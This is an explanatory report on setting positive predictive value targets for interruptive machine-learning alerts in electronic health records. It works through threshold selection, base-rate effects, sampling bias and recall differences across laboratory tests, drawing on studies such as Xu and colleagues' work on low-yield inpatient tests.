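# Positive predictive value as the design target for interruptive clinical alerts driven by machine learning

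## Interruptive alerts and the measures of their accuracy

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice while they work. Its most intrusive form is the interruptive alert, a message in the electronic health record that stops a clinician's work until they answer or dismiss it. Hospitals have long used rule-based alerts for drug allergies and interactions. Some now also use alerts driven by machine-learning models, which estimate from a patient's record how likely an event is, such as sepsis, a transfer to intensive care, or an unchanged blood test result. These models are sometimes wrong, so their designers have to decide how many false alerts to allow. One way is to fix in advance the alert's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of fired alerts that are correct. A team that sets PPV at 90 percent accepts one false alert for every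 nine correct ones, and accepts whatever share of cases the alert detects at that setting.

### Pop-ups and passive scores

Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, define interruptive alerts as pop-ups that require the user to act or acknowledge them. Lee, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, also count text pages and phone calls, because these divert clinicians' attention too. Some pop-ups are hard stops, which block an order, but most are easy to get past. Mahowald, who helped design a pop-up for blood-count orders, described it to CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, as a "soft stop", which the clinician can click through.

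The alternative to an interruptive alert is a passive display, which puts the model's output where clinicians can find it without interrupting them. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, describe software at Stanford Health Care that supports both approaches. In the passive version, a column of scores appears beside the names in the inpatient list, and a doctor who hovers over a score sees its recent trend. In the active version, a pop-up opens when the doctor takes an action such as signing a laboratory order. Hospitals also use worklists of high-risk patients and messages to a particular team, both described in the review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026). Of the 44 studies of working predictive models that Lee and colleagues collected, 22 used a passive display and 18 an interruptive one.

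The way an alert is displayed can greatly affect how clinicians respond, even when the model and the cutoff stay the same. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of a suicide-risk model in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The model estimated the patient's 30-day risk of a suicide attempt at 2 percent or more at 596 of 7,732 visits. The software then randomly assigned each of these visits to a pop-up or to a short notice in the patient's summary panel. Clinicians chose to assess the patient's risk in person at 42 percent of the pop-up visits and 4 percent of the others. The counting method probably widened this gap somewhat, because clinicians recorded the choice inside the alert, and at the other visits they had to hover over an icon before the alert appeared. Reviewers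 also found no assessment in the notes for nearly half of the pop-up visits where clinicians had chosen to assess. Even so, clinicians documented assessments at 22 percent of the pop-up visits and 4 percent of the others.

Clinicians do respond to pop-ups, but each one takes attention, and they respond less as alerts multiply (alert fatigue). The 15 clinicians whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston thought that an alert's intrusiveness should match the danger it warns of. The group was small and partly self-selected, but the principle is hard to dispute. It makes the alerts most relevant to this report harder to justify, because an unnecessary blood test puts nobody in immediate danger. The case for interrupting has to rest on timing, since a doctor can still decide against the test while ordering it.

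### From score to alert

A model produces a score, usually between 0 and 1, and people choose the threshold, the score at or above which the alert fires. In the kind of laboratory alert Corbin and colleagues describe, when a doctor signs an order, the record system sends the patient's identifier to the model's software, which fetches current data such as diagnoses, medications, vital signs and recent results. The model computes a score from these data, and if the score reaches the threshold, a pop-up opens on the doctor's screen. Models that monitor patients for deterioration usually run on a timer instead, for example scoring every patient in a unit every fifteen minutes.

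Designers can read the score as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. About nine in ten of the orders that a calibrated model scores at 0.9 have stable results.

### Daily blood tests

Doctors on hospital wards often order the same blood tests for the same patient every morning, usually a complete blood count (red cells, white cells and platelets) and a basic metabolic panel (salts and kidney function). In *Prevalence and Predictability of Low-Yield Inpatient Laboratory Diagnostic Tests*, Xu, Hom and colleagues (2019) studied repeat orders at Stanford University Hospital between mid-2014 and mid-2017. For the 20 highest-volume tests, doctors placed 792,397 orders within 24 hours of the previous one. Such repeats made up 47 percent of all basic metabolic panels. Many of the results were predictable, because as a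 patient's normal results accumulated over a week, the chance that the next would also be normal rose toward 100 percent.

In 2013 the Society of Hospital Medicine, which represents American doctors who work on hospital wards, advised its members not to repeat blood counts and chemistry tests while the patient and the results are stable. *Choosing Wisely in Adult Hospital Medicine* (Bulger, Nickel and colleagues) bases this advice on several studies that found no difference in deaths, readmissions or transfers to intensive care when hospitals tested less often. Estimates of how much testing is needless vary with who judges and what they count. *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit* (Devis, Catry and colleagues, 2024) gives 20 to 40 percent of all laboratory tests. *Re-Purposing the Ordering of Routine Laboratory Tests in Hospitalized Medical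 Patients (RePORT)* (2024), the protocol of a multicenter trial, gives 16 to 56 percent. *Should 'daily labs' be a quality priority in hospital medicine?* (Murphy and Schram, 2022) cites about 25 to 30 percent for daily blood counts and electrolyte panels alone.

The advice has not ended the habit. Trainee doctors write many of the orders, and earlier research reviewed in *Drivers of Routine Inpatient Laboratory Overuse and Preferred Stewardship Interventions Among Residents* (2026) found that team custom often leads them to order tests they consider unnecessary. Xu and colleagues add fear of missing something and worry about lawsuits. They also cite the difficulty of telling, at the moment of ordering, which test will be uninformative, which is the only one of these causes that a predictive model can help with.

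The clearest physical harm from the extra draws is blood loss. Whitehead, Williams and colleagues (2019) report in *Interventions to prevent iatrogenic anemia* that adults in intensive care lose roughly 340 to 660 mL a week to diagnostic tests, and that the risk of anemia rises by 18 percent with each 50 mL. They also report the sceptics' argument that severe illness both suppresses red cell production and calls for more testing, so testing and anemia occur together without one causing the other.

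On ordinary wards the loss is much smaller. Murphy and Schram start from a study in which every 100 mL of blood drawn lowered hemoglobin by 0.7 g/dL. Five days of routine tests take about 50 mL, which would lower it by 0.35 g/dL. If a quarter to a third of those tests are needless, they account for about 0.1 g/dL of the drop, against a normal adult level of roughly 12 to 17. That is negligible for most patients. It may matter for someone who is bleeding or has just had a heart attack, but such patients often need frequent tests.

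Blood draws also wake patients. *Early Morning Blood Draw Timing and Frequency Among Hospitalized Patients* (Colacci, Loffler and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.58 million draws on general medicine wards in 18 Ontario hospitals. Staff took 30 percent of them between four and seven in the morning, and 57 percent of admissions included at least one draw in those hours. The share ranged from 7 percent at one hospital to 69 percent at another, so much of the problem is scheduling, which a hospital can change without cancelling tests. Murphy and Schram point out that sleep and comfort improve only if the number of needle sticks falls. An alert that cancels the blood count while the chemistry panel goes ahead saves a tube of blood, but the patient still gets the needle stick.

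Bulger and colleagues cite an estimate of $150 per patient per day in charges for daily testing. Charges overstate the saving, because few payers pay them in full and because most of a laboratory's costs are equipment and staff, which it pays for whether or not a test runs. Murphy and Schram conclude that the harm is real but modest, and that hospitals should put proportionate effort into reducing it. If cancelling a needless test does only a little good, wrong alerts that cancel needed tests need not be very harmful or very common to offset the gain.

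A stability alert fires when a model predicts that a repeat test will probably show nothing new, and it suggests that the doctor reconsider the order. *SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized pilot of such an alert for blood counts in two hospitals.

### Four measures from one set of counts

Suppose doctors place 1,000 repeat orders, and 800 of them return stable results. The alert fires on 600 of the orders, and 560 of those return stable results.

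| | Result stable | Result changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fires | 560 | 40 | 600 |
| Alert stays silent | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means the event that the alert signals. For a stability alert that is a stable result, although a positive test in medicine is often bad news. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of scored cases that are positive (800 of 1,000, or 80 percent). PPV, which machine-learning researchers call precision, is 560 of 600 alerts, or 93 percent. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of positive cases for which the alert fires (560 of 800, or 70 percent). Specificity is the share of negative cases for which it does not fire (160 of 200, or 80 percent).

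PPV is the share of fired alerts that are correct, so it describes what an interrupted doctor experiences. Recall is the share of all stable results that trigger an alert, so it measures how much of the waste the alert can reach. Its denominator includes the 240 stable results that drew no alert. The baseline for PPV is the base rate: an alert that fired on all 1,000 orders, with no model behind it, would be right 80 percent of the time, so the model adds only the increase from 80 to 93 percent. A doctor can infer little from the absence of an alert, because 240 of the 400 orders without one were also stable.

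### When "positive" means abnormal

Papers on laboratory prediction do not agree on which outcome is the positive one. Xu and colleagues follow the diagnostic convention, in which an abnormal result is positive and a normal one negative. A correct prediction that a test will be normal then counts as a true negative, and the measure of how often such predictions are right becomes the negative predictive value (NPV). The arithmetic stays the same and every name changes. Applied to the 1,000 orders above:

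| Count | Name if "positive" is a stable result | Name if "positive" is a changed or abnormal result |
|---|---|---|
| 560 of 600 (93%) | PPV | NPV |
| 560 of 800 (70%) | Recall | Specificity |
| 160 of 200 (80%) | Specificity | Recall |
| 160 of 400 (40%) | NPV | PPV |

The labels PPV and NPV can mislead readers. For magnesium, Xu and colleagues report a PPV of 36 percent, an NPV of 91 percent and a specificity of 47 percent. Someone planning an alert for normal magnesium results who relied on the reported PPV would reject the model, even though the alert would be right 91 percent of the time and would catch 47 percent of the normal results. Usage can also vary within a paper. In the methods that Xu and colleagues describe, calling an abnormal result normal is a false negative, but their discussion refers to the same mistake when it describes keeping "false-positive results" to 5 percent.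 It is safest to ignore the labels and check which predictions are in the denominator.

Normal and stable results also differ. A patient with long-standing anemia may have a hemoglobin that is abnormal every day but stable, and a result can fall sharply while staying within the normal range. A model that predicts normal results and one that predicts stable results will therefore trigger alerts for different patients, regardless of which outcome is labeled positive.

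### Why the area under the curve is not enough

PPV, recall and specificity all depend on the threshold. To summarize a model in one figure, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the share of negative cases that wrongly trigger the alert, at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

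A designer cannot use AUROC to determine how often a fired alert will be right, partly because AUROC covers all thresholds while a live alert uses one, but mainly because it does not depend on the base rate. If the same alert, still with 70 percent recall and 80 percent specificity, were used in a group of patients in whom only 300 of 1,000 results will be stable, it would fire on 210 stable results and 140 that have changed. Its PPV would drop from 93 percent to 60 percent. If the model still ranked stable results above changed ones as well as before, its AUROC would not change.

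In Xu and colleagues' results, the model with the higher AUROC was less often right when it predicted a normal result. They chose a threshold for each test that was intended to make 95 percent of the "normal" predictions correct. The hemoglobin model had an AUROC of 0.94, and the potassium model had an AUROC of 0.81. On held-out patients, 81 percent of the hemoglobin model's normal predictions were right, compared with 92 percent of the potassium model's. Base rates explain most of this difference. Only 12 percent of potassium results were abnormal, so an alert on every potassium order would have been right 88 percent of the time. For hemoglobin, the published figures imply that close to nine in ten results were abnormal. The hemoglobin model also called only about one order in forty normal, which makes the 81 percent a somewhat noisy estimate. A hospital that chose its first alert by AUROC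 would have picked hemoglobin over potassium.

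## How a PPV target fixes the alert threshold

A team that wants 90 percent of its alerts to be right has to find the threshold using past cases with known outcomes. That threshold also determines how many cases the alert will catch and how often it will interrupt clinicians.

### Finding the threshold

The team starts with held-out cases, which come from patients whose records it did not use to train the model. For a stability alert, these are past repeat orders with their results. The team then takes five steps:

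1. Run the model on every held-out case to get a score.
2. Sort the cases from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Go down the list and compute the running PPV at each case, which is the number of positive cases so far divided by the number of cases so far.
4. Find the lowest score at which the running PPV still meets the target, and make it the threshold.
5. Read off the recall and the number of alerts at that threshold.

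This example applies the procedure to 20 repeat orders, 15 of which had stable results, with a PPV target of 90 percent. A real held-out set would have thousands of orders.

| Threshold | Alerts | Stable results among them | PPV | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7 | 7 | 100% | 47% |
| 0.94 | 8 | 7 | 88% | 47% |
| 0.91 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 11 | 10 | 91% | 67% |
| 0.86 | 12 | 10 | 83% | 67% |
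| 0.35 | 20 | 15 | 75% | 100% |

The lowest threshold that meets the target is 0.90. At 0.90, the alert would fire on 11 of the 20 orders and catch 10 of the 15 stable results. If the hospital's doctors place 2,000 such orders a month, they can expect about 1,100 alerts.

Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, but it can raise or lower PPV. In the table, PPV drops to 88 percent at the eighth order, where the model ranked a changed result too high, and returns to 90 percent two orders later. A designer who stopped at the first PPV below the target would keep the threshold at 0.95 and catch less than half of the stable results. *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (Kang, Gan and colleagues, 2020), a paper about finding rare items in large datasets, formally defines the rule as the smallest threshold at which precision in the labeled sample is at least the target.

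A plot of PPV against the share of cases flagged shows the trade-off. *Time-dependent prognostic accuracy measures for recurrent event data* describes such a plot with a horizontal line at the base rate, which for the 20 orders would be at 75 percent.

Designers do not need a calibrated model to set a threshold from a PPV target, because only the order of the scores matters. Rescaling the scores without changing their order changes the threshold's value but not which cases lie above it. A threshold of 0.90 therefore does not generally produce a PPV of 90 percent.

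### The odds formula

The base rate largely determines how hard a target is to reach, and a short derivation shows how strongly. Suppose a model scores N cases. The number of right alerts is N × base rate × recall. The number of wrong alerts is N × (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate, where the false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity. Dividing right alerts by wrong alerts cancels N:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [recall / false-positive rate]

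The left side is the odds that an alert is right. A PPV of 90 percent means odds of 9, or nine right alerts for each wrong one. Recall divided by the false-positive rate is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the alert is to fire on a positive case than on a negative one. *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, an overview of accuracy measures for medical tests, gives the same relation as Bayes' formula, in which the odds after a test result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

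The arithmetic holds for the 1,000 orders in the previous section. The base-rate odds were 800 to 200, or 4, and the likelihood ratio was 70 percent divided by 20 percent, or 3.5. Their product is 14, which is the ratio of the 560 right alerts to the 40 wrong ones.

A team cannot change the base rate in a given group of cases, so its PPV target determines the likelihood ratio that the alert must reach. For a target of 90 percent:

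| Base rate | Base-rate odds | Required likelihood ratio | Highest false-positive rate allowed at 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 4.9 | 1.8 | 43% |
| 50% | 1 | 9 | 8.9% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 36 | 2.2% |
| 2.8% | 0.029 | 312 | 0.26% |

An alert with 80 percent recall can meet a 90 percent PPV target while firing on more than two-fifths of negative cases if the base rate is 83 percent, but on only about one in 400 if the base rate is 2.8 percent. At a base rate of 90 percent or more, the required ratio of recall to false positive rate is 1 or less, so an alert on every order would meet the target.

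On a ROC plot, the required ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate is the slope of a straight line from the bottom left corner. Every threshold whose point lies on or above the line meets the target. *Web-based Real-Time Case Finding for the Population Health Management* applies this construction to software that searches health records for people who have diabetes but no diagnosis code for it. Its designers wanted a PPV of 90 percent and accepted lower sensitivity to get it, so they placed the cutoff where the line first crosses the curve.

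At a given prevalence, a PPV target fixes the likelihood ratio an alert needs, but two models can reach that ratio with very different recall. *Validation of epigenetic markers to identify colitis associated cancer* compared three models for detecting cancer in patients with colitis, an inflammation of the bowel. The target was a PPV of at least 20 percent at a prevalence of 4 percent, which requires a likelihood ratio of 6. Thresholds of 0.40, 0.28 and 0.50, each on its model's own scale, gave ratios of about 6, with recall of 58, 80 and 7 percent respectively. The model with 7 percent recall reached the ratio because it flagged only 1.2 percent of the patients without cancer. Recall varies in the same way between laboratory tests that share a PPV target.

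### A rare event in intensive care

Deterioration alerts usually fall at the low end of the base-rate table. Sadanandan (2026), in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*, trained a neural network on vital signs, laboratory values and radiology reports from 74,822 intensive-care stays. The model scores each patient every hour. An hour is labeled positive if, within the next 24 hours, the patient dies in the unit, starts drugs that raise blood pressure or goes on a ventilator. Of the 823,641 hours scored for held-out patients, 23,273 (2.8 percent) were labeled positive.

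At the threshold Sadanandan chose, the alert had a precision of 25.1 percent, a recall of 26.6 percent and a specificity of 97.7 percent. Even at that specificity, the false-positive rate of 2.3 percent gives a likelihood ratio of only about 12. A PPV of 90 percent would require a ratio of 312, about 27 times as high. The alert caught 6,193 positive cases and produced roughly 18,500 false alerts. To reach 90 percent with the same recall, the model would have to produce fewer than 700 false alerts.

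Sadanandan chose the threshold of 0.47 to maximize F1 on separate validation data, not to reach a PPV target. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alerts but miss more events. Sadanandan therefore sees the model mainly as a continuous risk score, with alerts reserved for the patients at highest risk.

The figures also show that a raw score may reveal little about PPV. Only a quarter of alerts with scores of 0.47 or more were correct. Sadanandan rescaled the scores with a single number, which cut the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.21 to 0.02. That result is optimistic because the number came from the test data. Even a perfect rescaling of this kind would not change the ranking, so it could not raise recall at any given PPV.

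Part of the difficulty comes from scoring every hour. About 48 percent of the stays included one of these events, so an alert that only had to predict whether an event would occur during a stay would need a likelihood ratio of about 10. That alert would be much less useful, though, because staff need to know when to act.

A low base rate also limits PPV for a much larger model. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on the records of about 900,000 patients. Of its 100 highest-ranked predictions of new heart failure, 27 proved right within two years, against a base rate of 1.1 percent. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 33, but a PPV of 90 percent would require a ratio of about 800. Flagging the top 1 percent of cases by five-year risk gave a PPV of 35 percent for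 heart failure and 0.86 percent for pancreatic cancer, which only about 0.15 percent of cases went on to develop.

Sometimes no threshold meets the target. A calibrated model's PPV cannot exceed the highest probability it assigns, so a model that never predicts a risk above 50 percent cannot reach a PPV of 90 percent. Similarly, for some of the laboratory tests that Xu and colleagues studied, no usable threshold made 95 percent of the "normal" predictions correct, and an alert for those tests would almost never have fired.

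### What the average hides

PPV is an average over all fired alerts, so alerts that are very likely to be correct can offset ones that are less likely to be. For example, a calibrated model might score 1,000 repeat orders that fall into three groups, with a 0.97, 0.85 or 0.60 probability of a stable result. About 835 of the results will be stable. If scores vary slightly within each group, a threshold can fall inside a group.

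| Probability of a stable result | Orders | Alerts at an average PPV of 90% | Wrong alerts among them | Alerts if each must reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 500 | 500 | 15 | 500 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 200 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 300 | 83 | 33 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 783 | 78 | 500 |

The 500 strongest orders exceed the target by 7 points each, which gives 35 more correct alerts than the target requires. The 200 orders at 0.85 fall 5 points short each and use up 10 of that surplus. Each order at 0.60 falls 30 points short, so the remaining 25 are enough to admit 83 of them. Recall is then about 84 percent. Those 83 alerts are about a tenth of the total but account for more than two-fifths of the false alerts.

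Because of this averaging, doctors can see more weak alerts when the model improves on the strong ones. If the model became more certain about the easy orders, raising their probability from 0.97 to 0.99, the same target would admit 117 of the orders at 0.60 instead of 83.

Statisticians who test thousands of hypotheses at once draw the same distinction. The tail-area false discovery rate is the error rate among all findings beyond a cutoff, and the local false discovery rate is the error rate among findings at one particular value. For alerts, the tail-area rate is 1 minus PPV, and the local rate at the threshold is the chance that an alert exactly there is wrong. *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) explains the difference geometrically. On a plot of wrong alerts against all alerts as the threshold is lowered, a straight line from the origin to a point on the curve has a slope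 equal to the error rate so far, and the tangent at that point has a slope equal to the error rate of the next alert. *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (2011) adds that the tail-area rate is an average of local rates, so it is lower than the local rate at the cutoff, provided that stronger evidence always means a lower chance of error. Under that condition, the weakest alerts are correct less often than the PPV indicates.

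Published tables of cutoffs show that PPV can be much higher than the risk of patients just above the cutoff. *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing* reports on a model that screens adults in Indian informal settlements. At a cutoff of 0.25, it flagged 258 people, of whom 192 (74 percent) had poor wellbeing. At 0.15, it flagged 294, of whom 195 (66 percent) did. PPV fell by only 8 points, although 33 of the 36 additional people were false positives. *A New Model for Screening for Late-Onset Preeclampsia in the Third Trimester*, on a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, recommends flagging women with a predicted risk above 5 percent, which gives a PPV of 21 percent. A doctor who knew only the PPV would estimate a risk of one in five for a woman just over the cutoff, although her predicted risk is about one in twenty.

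Designers can avoid this by setting a minimum probability for each alert. If the minimum in the example is 0.90, only 500 orders qualify, PPV rises to 97 percent, and recall falls to about 58 percent. The model must be well calibrated near the threshold, because the threshold is now a probability and ranking alone is no longer enough.

Whether a minimum of 0.90 is better than an average of 0.90 depends on how bad a wrong alert is compared with a needless test. Going from 500 alerts to 783 catches about 220 more stable results and adds 63 wrong alerts. The added alerts become less accurate as the threshold falls. The 200 orders at 0.85 produce 170 right alerts and 30 wrong ones, while the 83 at 0.60 produce 50 right and 33 wrong. A team that looks only at the average cannot see where it would have been sensible to stop, and a doctor cannot tell a weak alert from a strong one unless the pop-up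 displays the probability for that order.

### Sampling error in the measured PPV

A team has to estimate PPV from a limited number of validation alerts, although the examples so far have treated it as known. If 180 of 200 alerts are right, the estimate is 90 percent, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 86 to 94 percent. At the lower end, about one in seven of the alerts doctors see would be wrong, instead of one in ten.

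The precision of a PPV estimate depends on the number of alerts, so a large validation set may help less than it seems. If an alert fires on 2 percent of cases, a team needs 10,000 cases to get 200 alerts. The precision calculation also assumes that cases are independent, but daily orders for one patient resemble each other, so 200 alerts from 50 patients provide less information than 200 from 200 patients.

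Choosing the lowest passing threshold adds an upward bias, because the designer uses the same data to select the threshold and to estimate its PPV. Suppose the target is 90 percent, and at some threshold the true PPV is 89 percent and the alert fires 200 times in the validation set. The measured PPV will reach 90 percent or more by chance in over a third of such sets. When it does, the designer will accept that threshold or a lower one and report that it met the target. Trying more thresholds makes such a chance result more likely.

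Xu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Of the 12 high-volume stand-alone tests they list, one reached their 95 percent target on held-out patients, and the other 11 fell between 85 and 93 percent. If the misses were only random, about half the tests should have landed above the target. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because they set the thresholds on the same patients they used to train the models, and models usually perform better on their own training data.

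*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured a similar bias in a depression questionnaire. When researchers picked the cutoff that performed best in a sample, they overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. When they fixed the cutoff beforehand, the average estimates agreed with the values in the whole population.

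The errors can be far larger for rare events. When Kang and colleagues repeatedly applied the lowest-passing-threshold rule with a precision target of 90 percent, more than half of the runs had a true precision below 65 percent, and some were as low as 20 percent. Their labels were limited and the events made up 1 percent of records or less, so a stability alert with thousands of labeled orders should fall short of its target by much less.

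The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one held-out set and measure PPV on another. That estimate is unbiased, but it may well be below the target. To be confident of meeting a 90 percent target, a team has to require a higher PPV in the validation data. With 200 alerts and an exact binomial calculation, at most 12 can be wrong (a measured PPV of 94 percent) for 95 percent confidence that the true PPV is at least 90 percent. If the team compares 20 thresholds, it can divide the permitted 5 percent chance of error among them, as Kang and colleagues do to correct for multiple attempts. Then at most 8 of the 200 alerts can be wrong (a measured PPV of 96 percent).

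*ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the same kind of exact bound for an image classifier that declines to answer when it is unsure. The designers fix the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels, and the bound covers all the thresholds at once, so it remains valid after the designers pick the best one. The bound applies to the overall error rate, not to individual images, and it holds only if future cases come from the same population as the calibration cases, which a hospital cannot assume after launch.

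The stricter rule lowers recall by an amount that depends on the data. In the example with three groups of orders, requiring the lower confidence bound to reach 90 percent, without correcting for trying several thresholds, would stop the list at about 742 alerts instead of 783 and reduce recall from 84 to 81 percent. The loss can be much larger. *Efficient Precision Control in Object Detection Models* (2025) reports that testing candidate thresholds in a fixed sequence met the precision guarantee for software that counts ovarian follicles in medical images, but with a "dramatic drop" in recall.

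The choice of bound also matters. Kang and colleagues used a normal approximation, which is reliable only for large samples. In *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) found cases where this method missed its target more than 75 percent of the time, when it was supposed to miss at most 10 percent of the time. Their own method starts with the highest thresholds, labels enough cases to judge each one, and stops when a threshold appears to miss the target. Its guarantee also holds for small samples, and in the best case the method more than doubled recall compared with the earlier one.

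Much of that work aims to reduce the number of labels needed, because labels are expensive when an expert has to review each case. A hospital planning a stability alert has an easier task, because its laboratory system already holds the result of every repeat test it has run. With about 3,500 validation alerts, the interval around a PPV of 90 percent narrows to plus or minus one percentage point.

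## Why recall differs between laboratory tests at the same target

If a hospital sets the same PPV target for every laboratory alert, recall will differ widely between tests. Xu and colleagues show this most fully, because they built each test's model in the same way and gave every test the same target.

### One method and one target

The study covers 191,506 inpatients. According to CLN Stat, a newsletter for laboratory professionals, 116,637 were at Stanford University Hospital, 60,929 at the University of Michigan and 13,940 at the University of California, San Francisco. For each test, the researchers drew a random sample of up to 10,000 orders, trained models on three-quarters of the patients and tested them on the rest. The models used only information available before the doctor placed the order. Some earlier models estimated one result from others in the same blood sample, such as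 ferritin from the rest of an iron panel, so their estimates came too late to prevent a test.

At Stanford, each order came with 875 items of information, including earlier results, vital signs, other illnesses, the time since admission and the team treating the patient. An automatic selection step cut these to 43. The researchers tried eight kinds of algorithm, and two that combine many decision trees usually did best. On tests that return a single result (stand-alone tests), the models' mean AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.67 for a baseline that predicted the last result would repeat.

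The researchers chose their 95 percent target because they judged that another test adds little once a doctor is that sure of the result. They also tried targets of 99, 90 and 80 percent and found that the approach also worked at those levels.

This table lists the 12 high-volume stand-alone tests at Stanford in order of base rate. Because the alert announces a normal result, the published NPV and specificity are relabeled as PPV and recall. The last column is the share of all orders on which the alert would fire.

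| Test | AUROC | Base rate of normal results | PPV | Recall | Orders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood culture, aerobic and anaerobic | 0.66 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| Blood culture, two aerobic | 0.62 | 91% | 93% | 54% | 53% |
| Potassium | 0.81 | 88% | 92% | 91% | 87% |
| Magnesium | 0.76 | 74% | 91% | 47% | 39% |
| Lactate | 0.87 | 71% | 91% | 74% | 58% |
| Troponin I | 0.92 | 67% | 93% | 79% | 57% |
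| Phosphorus | 0.74 | 67% | 88% | 30% | 23% |
| Lactate dehydrogenase | 0.93 | 53% | 95% | 65% | 37% |
| Sodium | 0.92 | 43% | 93% | 35% | 16% |
| Partial thromboplastin time | 0.86 | 39% | 87% | 17% | 7.5% |
| Ionized calcium | 0.72 | 39% | 90% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Prothrombin time | 0.89 | 20% | 85% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

Nearly all of these PPVs are below the 95 percent target, so the recall figures are somewhat too high. A threshold strict enough to reach the target would usually catch fewer normal results.

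### Base rate and separation

Recall appears to depend partly on how common normal results are, even when models rank results about equally well. The models for lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, and partial thromboplastin time, a measure of clotting, have AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.86. But 71 percent of lactate results are normal, compared with 39 percent of clotting results. The lactate alert catches 74 percent of normal results and the clotting alert 17 percent, and the clotting alert is also wrong more often.

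Troponin I, a marker of heart damage, and phosphorus have the same base rate, 67 percent, so their recall differs because of how well the model separates normal results from abnormal ones. The troponin alert, with an AUROC of 0.92, catches 79 percent of normal results, while the phosphorus alert, with an AUROC of 0.74, catches 30 percent, again at a lower PPV.

High recall can also come from a model that raises PPV only slightly above the base rate. The potassium model raises it by 4 points, while the troponin model raises it by 26. The larger of the two blood-culture rows is a more extreme case. A blood culture looks for bacteria in the bloodstream, and about 92 percent of cultures find none. Among the orders the model flags, that figure is 93 percent. The model's recall is 93 percent because it flags 92 percent of all orders, and it would also flag 84 percent of the cultures that do grow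 bacteria.

When the base rate is this close to the target, recall also varies unpredictably. The two kinds of blood-culture order have nearly the same base rate, similar AUROCs and the same PPV of 93 percent, yet one alert identifies 93 percent of negative cultures and the other 54 percent. If PPV barely changes as the threshold moves, many thresholds will look equally acceptable, and chance variation in the data determines which one the procedure picks.

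The tests at the bottom of the table have too few alerts to estimate PPV precisely. If the held-out set for prothrombin time, another clotting test, had about 2,500 orders, the alert fired on about 20 of them and was right on 17. That is a PPV of 85 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 62 to 97 percent. The recall of 3.6 percent is more informative because it is based on the roughly 500 normal results in the set, and it means that a prothrombin alert at this target would rarely fire.

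### Recall and the number of tests

An alert with modest recall can avoid more tests than one with high recall if doctors order the test more often. Stanford doctors placed 4,246 magnesium orders per 1,000 hospital encounters, but only 752 stand-alone potassium orders. The magnesium alert, with a recall of 47 percent, would flag about 1,500 normal results per 1,000 encounters, while the potassium alert, with a recall of 91 percent, would flag about 600. The magnesium alert would produce about 150 wrong alerts per 1,000 encounters, compared with about 50 for the potassium alert.

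An alert may not prevent some tests even when it can predict that their results will be normal. Xu and colleagues note that regulatory requirements on sepsis care drive much of the repeat lactate testing, so a doctor may have to order the test whatever the model predicts. HIV and pregnancy screens are nearly always normal too, but hospitals run them because one missed case is serious enough to justify the other tests. For such tests, recall measures how predictable normal results are, but it is a poor guide to how many tests an alert would prevent.

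### What a stricter or looser target would require

Under the odds formula, the same target requires different likelihood ratios (recall divided by the false-positive rate) for different tests. The table below gives the ratio an alert needs at each of the four targets and the ratio the Stanford model reached at its chosen threshold.

| Test | Base rate | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target | 99% target | Ratio reached |
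|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium | 88% | none needed | 1.2 | 2.6 | 14 | 1.6 |
| Troponin I | 67% | 2.0 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 49 | 6.6 |
| Sodium | 43% | 5.3 | 12 | 25 | 131 | about 18 |
| Albumin | 16% | 21 | 47 | 100 | 520 | no alert |

To reach the same target, the sodium model had to be about 18 times as likely to fire on a normal result as on an abnormal one, while the potassium model needed a ratio of 1.6. The sodium alert therefore catches only 35 percent of normal results, although the model ranks them very well. The base rate of normal sodium results is probably low because doctors tend to order sodium by itself for patients whose sodium is already out of range, and get it from a panel for everyone else.

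Raising the target from 80 to 99 percent multiplies the required ratio by about 25 for every test. A potassium alert would need no model at 80 percent, but at 99 percent even potassium would need a ratio of 14, more than eight times what the model achieved.

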